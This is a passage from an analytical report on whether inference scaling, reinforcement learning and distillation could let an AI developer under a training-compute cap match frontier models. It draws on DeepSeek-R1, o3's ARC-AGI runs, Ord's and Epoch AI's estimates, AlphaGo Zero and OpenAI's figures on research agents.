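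*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) took the same idea much further. With well-chosen search, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and a 7-billion model beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The differences in size are impressive, but the tests are no longer difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both MATH-500 and AIME 2025 under "legacy evaluations".

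### What o3 paid for its last twelve points

The best-known demonstration of heavy inference is OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The test's puzzles use small coloured grids, and the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored 5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on 100 unpublished puzzles.

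| | Low-compute run | High-compute run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the second differed only in making more attempts. The second run used about 170 times the compute and cut the failure rate from 24% to 12.5%. The costs are based on a price of $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize applied in a later revision. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

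It is hard to determine how much of the jump from 5% to 75.7% came from inference. Even the cheaper run used a third of a million tokens per puzzle, but o3 was also a new kind of model, and OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize believed that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to that score. It could only guess how o3 searched, and suggested that the model applied something like AlphaGo's method to chains of thought. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, o3 failed about 9% even with 1,024 attempts each.

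ARC Prize thought at the time that ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation, because a combination of low-compute contest entries had scored 81% on another private set. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one in the experiment, and it scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests. Newer models have since scored much higher.

### Whether extra tokens close the gap

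All three experiments gave more inference to one model at a time. But a capped developer also has to consider rivals, or earlier models, that have more training and can use extra inference too. If the developer's model and a better-trained one gain equally, the gap between them stays the same. Ruiloba Portilla examined this by comparing how much the scores of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b rose between their low and high reasoning settings.

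On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests models as customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks, though the pattern was imperfect. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the easier tests were already within the smaller model's ability.

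Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. The SciCode result suggests the opposite. If the larger model gains five times as much from the same increase in tokens, extra inference widens the gap, and the two kinds of compute are complements rather than substitutes. The smaller model can catch up by running longer only where it gains more than the larger one. The evidence for either pattern is thin, because each slope comes from two settings, and a ratio of two small differences can vary a lot by chance. Artificial Analysis also now lists SciCode and the telecoms part of tau2-bench as legacy tests.

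The point where extra tokens stop helping has also generally risen. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens used by the highest-scoring run generally grew from one half-year to the next, except on the test of long documents. In most periods, though, the run that used the most tokens did not score highest. Better training seems to let models benefit from longer reasoning, and a developer under a cap would still get whatever part of that improvement comes from better methods rather than more compute.

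### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and on the version with code, its accuracy rose.

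Another task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 put more weight on sleep and stress, which were much weaker predictors. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy came when Gema and colleagues did not set the reasoning length and compared the shortest and longest of five answers to the same question. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This comparison can mislead because a model that goes wrong early may write more while trying to recover, in which case the error causes the length. Results were more mixed when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, which better tests whether longer reasoning causes errors.

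They also had to design the tasks specially, because longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Further training can remove the problem in some cases. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) started with an audio model whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the final answer, longer reasoning improved accuracy, which peaked at 77.1%. That peak came at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so there was little room to scale. Overlong reasoning seems to be a minor problem that a developer under a training compute cap could mostly train away or avoid by stopping the model earlier.

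Visual perception is harder to improve with extra inference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can reason only about what it has extracted from the image. If it has miscounted the mugs, a longer chain of thought starts from the wrong number.

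Other recent tests fit this explanation:

- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. Perception accounted for 53% and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the picture did not show directly.
- In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models failed 16% of 2,876 items in all three runs, so 24 attempts produced no correct answer. For counting, the share was 62%.
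- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) ran six models at their highest effort settings in July. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the tasks, against 96.1% for people.

Letting a model re-examine an image with tools to crop and enlarge it does not reliably fix weak vision. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. More training compute is not a reliable fix either. GPT-6 Astra, the product of the largest reported training run, led outright in 11 of the 21 abilities that *HumanSightBench* measured, but Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max beat it on colour perception. A developer under a training compute cap could not rely on inference to overcome weak vision, but it might not start far behind the leaders.

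### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest search so far produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, published in September 2026. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

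Mathematics suits this kind of search because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, as it did here. Checking intermediate steps matters even more than checking the final result. If a proof has ten steps and an agent gets each one right one time in ten, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds one time in ten billion. If a checker confirms each step before the next begins, the agents need about ten attempts per step, or about a hundred in total.

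The search probably used little compute compared with training. If every agent had kept a whole H100 busy the entire time, the search would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the 10^27 FLOP used to train Astra. This is likely an overestimate, because one set of chips serves many agents at once. The estimate is three times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, but that threshold does not cover inference.

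A search on this scale does not show that inference can replace training, because the agents ran on a frontier model. Without that training, they might have been unable to complete some step of the proof, however many agents tried. Nobody has shown a model from a 10^24 FLOP run doing anything similar. The search's contribution is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a good strategy, and finding one may be the hardest part to do by search.

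### What a capped developer could still improve

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper on AI governance, raises the same concern as Ord, that inference could lift a permitted model to frontier-level capabilities. For some work this is plausible. A capped developer could keep improving at formal proofs, programming tasks with good tests, and design problems where software can score each candidate, such as making a program run faster. It would need many chips and a model that occasionally succeeds at these tasks. The list of such tasks would grow as better training methods made permitted models stronger.

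Extra inference would help much less with work that nobody can check quickly, such as a business strategy, a legal argument or the choice of a research direction. A vote among attempts gives only the model's most common answer, and a reward model trained under the same cap may miss the same mistakes. Longer reasoning also doesn't supply facts that the model never learned. Snell and colleagues chose maths partly because they expected inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. An agent with internet access can look up missing facts, but it still has to judge what it finds.

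The need for a checker also reduces the risk of someone misusing a small model by running it for a very long time on a few questions. If a person who wants a chemical weapon gets 100 recipes from such a model and two are correct, no program can tell them which two. Testing the recipes takes a laboratory, materials and time, and every failure risks injury or discovery. A larger model that gets the recipe right on most attempts would be much more dangerous, because the person could simply choose the most common answer.

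## Can reinforcement learning make up for a smaller pretraining run?

Extra inference works best when a model occasionally solves a problem and a program can identify the successes. Reinforcement learning depends on the same two conditions, but it uses the successes to update the model so that it succeeds more often on a single attempt. A developer under a training cap could therefore pretrain a smaller base model and use much more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so it normally counts as training too. The swap helps only if a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more capability than the FLOP of pretraining it replaces.

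### Sixteen attempts at every question

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full public account of the process. DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning to turn the base model of DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in subjects such as maths, programming and science. A program scored each attempt without grading the reasoning itself. It gave equal weight to whether the attempt was correct, meaning that its final answer matched the known one or its code passed the tests, and to whether the reasoning and the answer were in the right format.

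The training algorithm then gave each attempt a weight by taking its score, subtracting the average for the 16 attempts at the same question, and dividing by their standard deviation. If all 16 had the right format and 4 had the right answer, each correct attempt got a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 earned the same score, for instance because every answer was wrong, every weight was zero and the model learned nothing from that question. The algorithm adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of positively weighted attempts more probable and those of negatively weighted attempts less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the model. It then repeated the process with the next 32 questions.

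DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly went back over its own steps, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

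Most of the chip time in this loop goes to inference, because the model has to write every attempt in full, including the failures, one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, DeepSeek's serving speed for the finished model, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes about eleven minutes. The update is much faster because chips can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. Writing and updating are closer to equal in the number of operations they need. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts 4 FLOP per active parameter for writing each token with V3 and another 4 for learning from it.

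### What DeepSeek and xAI spent

Pretraining V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export controls. At $2 an hour, that is $5.3 million. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours ($202,000), under 4% of the pretraining time. Getting from V3 to the released R1, including a further round of reinforcement learning, took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000.

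Epoch AI earlier estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. It had to guess the number of attempts per step and used 65,536, a figure from an older DeepSeek project. DeepSeek later reported 512. With 512 attempts and Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, the total falls to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. An average of 10,000 tokens would give 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' estimates for V3 and R1 imply that turning V3 into R1 took about 10^24 FLOP, which therefore looks far too high.

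So R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 0.2% to 0.5% of V3's operations but almost 4% of its chip-hours, which means an operation took roughly 8 to 20 times as much chip time as one in pretraining. Besides the slow text generation, the chips had to wait for programs to run the model's code, and DeepSeek's software moved the models out of the chips' memory after each phase.

xAI used reinforcement learning on a completely different scale. A chart from its launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025, which Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces, suggests that the company put about as much compute into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. Half of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 25,000 times as much as R1-Zero's.

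OpenAI moved in the same direction in smaller steps. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which almost certainly refers to compute for reinforcement learning, and came out four months later. GPT-5 then used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. It is the closest well-documented case of a leading developer relying on post-training instead of a larger run. Epoch AI attributed the choice partly to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken more time, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training productively. GPT-6 Astra's run of nearly 10^27 FLOP fits that forecast.

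### What "ten times the compute" means

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives the most favourable figure for replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning. It estimates that reasoning training was worth about ten times the pretraining compute on some benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then found the compute at which the curve matched a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the pretraining compute of the model's likely base. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, this "compute-equivalent gain" was about 9, which means that GPT-4o, o1's likely base, would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1.

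Across three maths and science benchmarks and two model families, the central estimate was that reasoning training raised scores as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute would, with estimates ranging from 1-fold to 100-fold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models. Taken at face value, the central estimate means that a developer could cut pretraining from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, add reasoning training and keep the same score.

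However, part of the gain comes from inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI treats as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even in its ordinary mode, and 10 to 20 times as many again when it reasoned at length. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to training and longer reasoning. A capped developer can't count both the full tenfold gain and the exchange rate between training and inference, because both include the benefit of longer answers.

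Ord, in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), attributes even less of the gain to the training itself. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, reasoning training raised the score by 6 percentage points at the same answer length, and reasoning up to 30 times longer added another 28. Some of the disagreement with Epoch AI comes from how the gains are counted, since the half that Epoch AI assigns to training includes the effect of longer answers in the ordinary mode. The extra tokens help little without the training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a vote over 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while a single answer from R1 scored 79.8%.

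Developers have also mostly used up the tenfold gain. Every leading developer now trains its models to reason, so a company forced by a cap to drop from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP would already have used it. The gain also doesn't apply to every task. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, with little sign of one in creative writing or in guessing where a photo was taken. The benchmarks that showed improvement tend to test tasks with checkable answers, which developers can most easily train on.

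### How much more it can give

Under a cap, it matters whether developers can get further gains by scaling up reinforcement learning. Ord doubts they can, first because a model can learn so little from each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that each token of pretraining text provides about 3 bits of information for most of the process. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which provides at most one bit. For an agent that works through a million tokens before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, Ord estimates that the model gets about a millionth as much information per FLOP as in pretraining.

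These are upper limits, and Ord concedes that some bits are far more useful than others. At one bit per attempt, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero carried at most about 650 kilobytes of information about right and wrong answers. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text carried over 5 terabytes at 3 bits per token. Yet reinforcement learning raised the AIME score fivefold. The base model presumably had most of the necessary skills already, and reinforcement learning made it use them reliably.

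Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning gives depth without breadth. DeepMind's Go programs became superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining on a vast range of human writing improves thousands of skills that developers did not target, and Ord expects fewer of these untargeted gains as reinforcement learning takes over. A developer under a compute cap who replaced some pretraining with reinforcement learning might therefore produce a model that matches a larger one on maths and programming but falls behind it on most other things.

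Ord's other argument relies on OpenAI's published charts for o1. On AIME, 100 times more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord found the same pattern in o3's training curve, which rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. With ten times the reinforcement learning of o1, o3 also needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. As a rule, a given gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning as of inference.

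Early on, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, as they seem to have for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks the gains that take little extra compute end at that point.

Ord takes a hundredfold increase in pretraining to be worth about 1,000 times more inference, which by the same rule would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match. Making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining would then take about 1,000 times more reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer had planned to use 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 10^22 for reinforcement learning, about R1-Zero's amount, but a cap then limited training to 10^24. The developer would need 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning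 to make up the difference, which is ten times the whole cap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that Ord's estimate rests on very little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original charts, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. More importantly, a better algorithm can change the slope. Epoch AI cites ScaleRL, a training recipe that improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If the slope doubled, reinforcement learning would be as effective as inference in Ord's comparison, and the developer in the example would need about 30 times more reinforcement learning instead of 1,000 times more. That comes to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which fits under the cap with room left for a somewhat smaller pretraining run. Whether the swap is feasible therefore depends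 on a slope that outsiders can't measure at the relevant scale.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, on tasks a model can already solve with more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But it points out that reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference could solve before, particularly long, multi-step ones.

The evidence on ScaleRL comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate on held-out maths problems grows with reinforcement learning, mostly for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their formula for the pass rate after compute C is

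R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. If B is 1, a run of ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and ten times more compute adds only another 8 points.

Khatri and colleagues could predict the rest of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half. Further training with the same model, data and method should not take ScaleRL above its ceiling of 61%, but changes to the method could raise that ceiling. In one early experiment, using a more precise number format in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A compute cap would not prevent such improvements.

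A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argued that the ceiling matters less in practice, because the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute that most developers can afford. A simpler law, in which every doubling of compute brings the same gain, fitted the data about as well. Forecasts from either law were highly reliable for maths up to twice the compute used in fitting, but varied more for coding and planning. Nobody has shown that such forecasts hold over the 30-fold increase in compute that the swap would need on optimistic assumptions, let alone a 1,000-fold increase.

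Epoch AI also suggests that reinforcement learning could be limited by the supply of hard problems with checkable answers, because a developer might not be able to write or generate enough varied ones. Epoch concluded in 2025 that reasoning training could grow somewhat further but probably not by many orders of magnitude, because within about a year it would reach the size of the largest training runs and could then grow only as fast as they did. Under a fixed cap, total training compute would not grow at all.

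### What a weak base model cannot learn

A smaller pretraining run also makes reinforcement learning less effective, which is the most serious problem with substituting one for the other. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts, and it is trained on groups of 16 attempts. About 19% of groups contain no success and teach it nothing, but it can learn from most of the rest. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups contain no success, and at 0.1%, 98% do. The developer still spends compute on every attempt, so a weaker base model learns less from the same compute, and learns nothing from problems it never solves.

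DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters and up. Even then the base model mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of the same kind of training, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

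Khatri and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher.

Reinforcement learning can still help small models. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, up from 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. Khatri and colleagues describe another project, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model level with larger ones on some benchmarks. Success seems to depend mainly on how often the base model happens to produce a right answer, and for a narrow subject the choice of pretraining text can make up for some missing compute.

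*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how scores after reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models that predicted text better after pretraining ended with higher scores. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster as reinforcement learning compute increased. The formula can also be used to find the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises as the total budget grows.

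If the formula holds, a developer whose total compute is reduced by a cap should put a smaller share into reinforcement learning than before, and a larger share into pretraining. The budgets in the calculation ran only from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, at least a thousand times below a cap of 10^24, so the best division at that scale could be quite different. But the calculation agrees with DeepSeek's failures and the results for Llama 4 Scout, and all three suggest that pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements more than substitutes.

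### Fifty million attempts

A developer can skip pretraining by continuing to train an existing model. The MIRI draft tries to close this route with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. That is small compared with a frontier run, but it still allows a lot of reinforcement learning. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 10,000-token attempt at a task takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and the limit allows about 50 million attempts. Including the compute for updating the model, at another 4 to 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, reduces this to between 12 and 17 million.

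That is still two to three times as many attempts as R1-Zero made, with a model almost three times as large. The table compares the limit with four actual runs. The Grok 4 figure assumes an equal split between its two stages.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 10^22 | about 0.1 |
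| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 1.5 × 10^23 | about 1.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 2.5 × 10^26 | about 2,500 |

Epoch AI supplies the figures for the Microsoft and Nvidia models. Both learned from stronger models' written reasoning, a form of distillation, before their reinforcement learning began, so Phi-4-reasoning's tiny compute total is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do alone. R1-Zero had no such stage, and its run would have been well within the cap.

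The margin disappears if inspectors estimate compute from chip-hours instead of counting operations. R1-Zero's 101,000 hours on H800s would amount to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' full 16-bit speed, three times the limit. Inspectors can check chips and hours most easily, so the same treaty limit could permit or forbid R1-Zero depending on the counting method.

In either case, a limit of 10^23 could not keep a determined group from getting an early reasoning model. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's run, a thousand H100s would reach it in about four days, for less than $200,000 at $2 an hour. The limit would prevent a repeat of Grok 4's reinforcement learning, but the resulting loss of capability depends on the disputed slope. By Ord's rule, a developer could offset a 2,500-fold cut in reinforcement learning with about 50 times more inference, at least on tests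 like AIME and as long as the score had not plateaued. If reinforcement learning scales better than Ord thinks, the loss is larger.

The limit would matter most for long tasks. Developers can divide reinforcement learning compute between more attempts, longer attempts and more updates, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats as a single allocation problem. An agent learning to do hours of programming work may need a million tokens per attempt. At that length, 10^23 FLOP is enough for only 500,000 attempts, or about 150,000 if it also has to cover the updates, and each attempt gives the model a single signal of whether it succeeded. Enough compute to make a base model good at competition problems might be far too little to make it a good software engineer.

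## Can inference be turned back into better models?

A cap on single training runs would leave a large developer with far more chips than its permitted runs could use. Besides using the spare chips to answer users' questions at greater length, the developer could use them to improve its next permitted model. It could run an existing model for a long time to produce good answers, then train a new model to give such answers directly. It could also run AI agents that look for better training methods. Either way, the developer would get more capability from each FLOP of permitted training.

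### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned Go without studying any human games, is the clearest case of a program that used inference to improve its skill. Ord uses it to explain iterated distillation and amplification, in which a developer gives a model extra inference (amplification), trains a new model to match the result without the extra inference (distillation), and repeats.

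DeepMind started with a neural network whose parameters were random. Given a board position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of which player would win. Each round then went as follows:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before every move, a search program explored possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times to pick promising moves and judge the resulting positions.
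2. Because the search looked ahead, it chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. DeepMind trained the network further, so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its forecasts of the winner came closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next round, which made the search stronger too.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero was able to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Ord gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

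| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

The bottom row matters most for a training cap. The network began with random moves and ended up playing at a professional level without search. But the distillation was far from complete, because search still added 2,130 points, which in theory means odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the bare network.

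### The same loop for language models

For a language model, amplification would mean long reasoning or many attempts at each question. The developer would train a new model to give the resulting answers quickly, then amplify that model. Ord's main reason for hope is that good text is scarce, and an amplified model could write better text than an ordinary one and filter out the worst existing text. The internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4, but much of it is poor. Court documents show that Meta turned to a library of pirated books because it could not reach GPT-4's level without them. Each round of amplification and training might take much less time than the wait between large pretraining runs.

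Generating the training data takes little compute compared with what large developers own. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about 2. A model could therefore write all the training text for a successor of its own size with a third of the compute needed to train it. If the developer used 100 times as much inference for every token it kept, generating the data would take 33 times the training compute. For a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or half a day on a fleet the size of Colossus 2 running at half speed. The run would still be legal unless the rules counted the compute used to generate its data.

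Ord is unsure whether the loop would work. It might stop improving the model after a few rounds, need too many rounds, or take years of engineering. It might also need a larger model at each step, which would be the most serious problem under a cap because a developer could not keep enlarging the model for long. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory use the method successfully for language models.

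A year later the public evidence is still indirect. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions are in place, although the data cannot show whether anyone is running the loop. Models have been shrinking relative to the standard pretraining recipe, by about half every 15 months, and the cost of running a fixed set of evaluations has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, so long chains of reasoning are becoming cheap to produce. This is weak evidence of the loop, because a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would make the same choices. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, take it as obvious that the laboratories use a lot of synthetic data (model-generated text), but do not test whether it can extend a training set without hurting the model.

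### When generated data makes a model worse

The usual objection is that a model trained on model output degrades. Suppose a fact appears in one document per million. If a model imitates its training text perfectly and writes a million new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn it. Over several generations, rare material disappears and errors accumulate. Researchers call this model collapse and have produced it in small models trained repeatedly on their own raw output.

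A developer can avoid most of this by keeping human text in the mix and filtering what the model writes. Whether each new model improves on the last then depends on how well the filter works, but a mediocre checker is enough as long as its mistakes are random. In the earlier example of a model that is right 2% of the time and a checker that also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, about 29% of the accepted answers were right. If a new model trained on them is right 29% of the time, the same checker raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 89% in the next round and 99% in the one after.

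A checker's errors usually aren't independent from one round to the next. If it accepts the same wrong answers every time, the new model learns to give those answers, all of them pass, and the share of right answers stays at 29% however many rounds the developer runs.

Go, mathematics and programming are special because their results can be checked without relying on the model's own judgment. The rules of Go decide who has won, and a proof checker does not share the model's blind spots. Tests for computer programs are a little less reliable, since a wrong program can pass them. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them intensively and keeping the best, but a model would have to judge which are best, and its blind spots would pass into the next generation. Ord allows that the loop might produce superhuman ability in only a few domains. That is limited reassurance for anyone trying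 to slow AI, because much of AI research is mathematics and programming.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is easier when a stronger teacher already exists, and the teacher can belong to another company. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B reached 47% on AIME through its own reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on about 800,000 worked examples from the much larger R1, it reached 72.6%.

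The distillation took very little compute. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 15% of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. A developer under that draft could therefore distil such a model without asking permission.

Under a cap on new training runs, developers could also still use the best existing models to train new ones. GPT-6 Astra was trained with a thousand times the permitted compute, and OpenAI could train a permitted model on its answers. Competitors could do the same through the public service, though less well, because OpenAI does not show its models' raw reasoning. The new model would learn as much of GPT-6 Astra's skill as a small model can hold, mostly on the kinds of questions in the training set.

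However, distilling rivals' models would mainly help companies that are behind, and would move existing abilities into smaller models that are cheaper to run. Surpassing the best existing model requires an amplified teacher, which has the difficulties described above.

### Agents as researchers

The other use for spare chips is to run agents that do AI research. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two instalments of its *Research acceleration* series. The November instalment, *The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

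This work already takes a lot of inference. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of inference a day at list prices. By the November report, the figure was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. In August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

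People still directed the work. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because whatever agents do worst will become the bottleneck. Its target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

### A sevenfold acceleration

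If agents were already making research much faster, the speedup might show up in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 as a possible basis for shared safety limits. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

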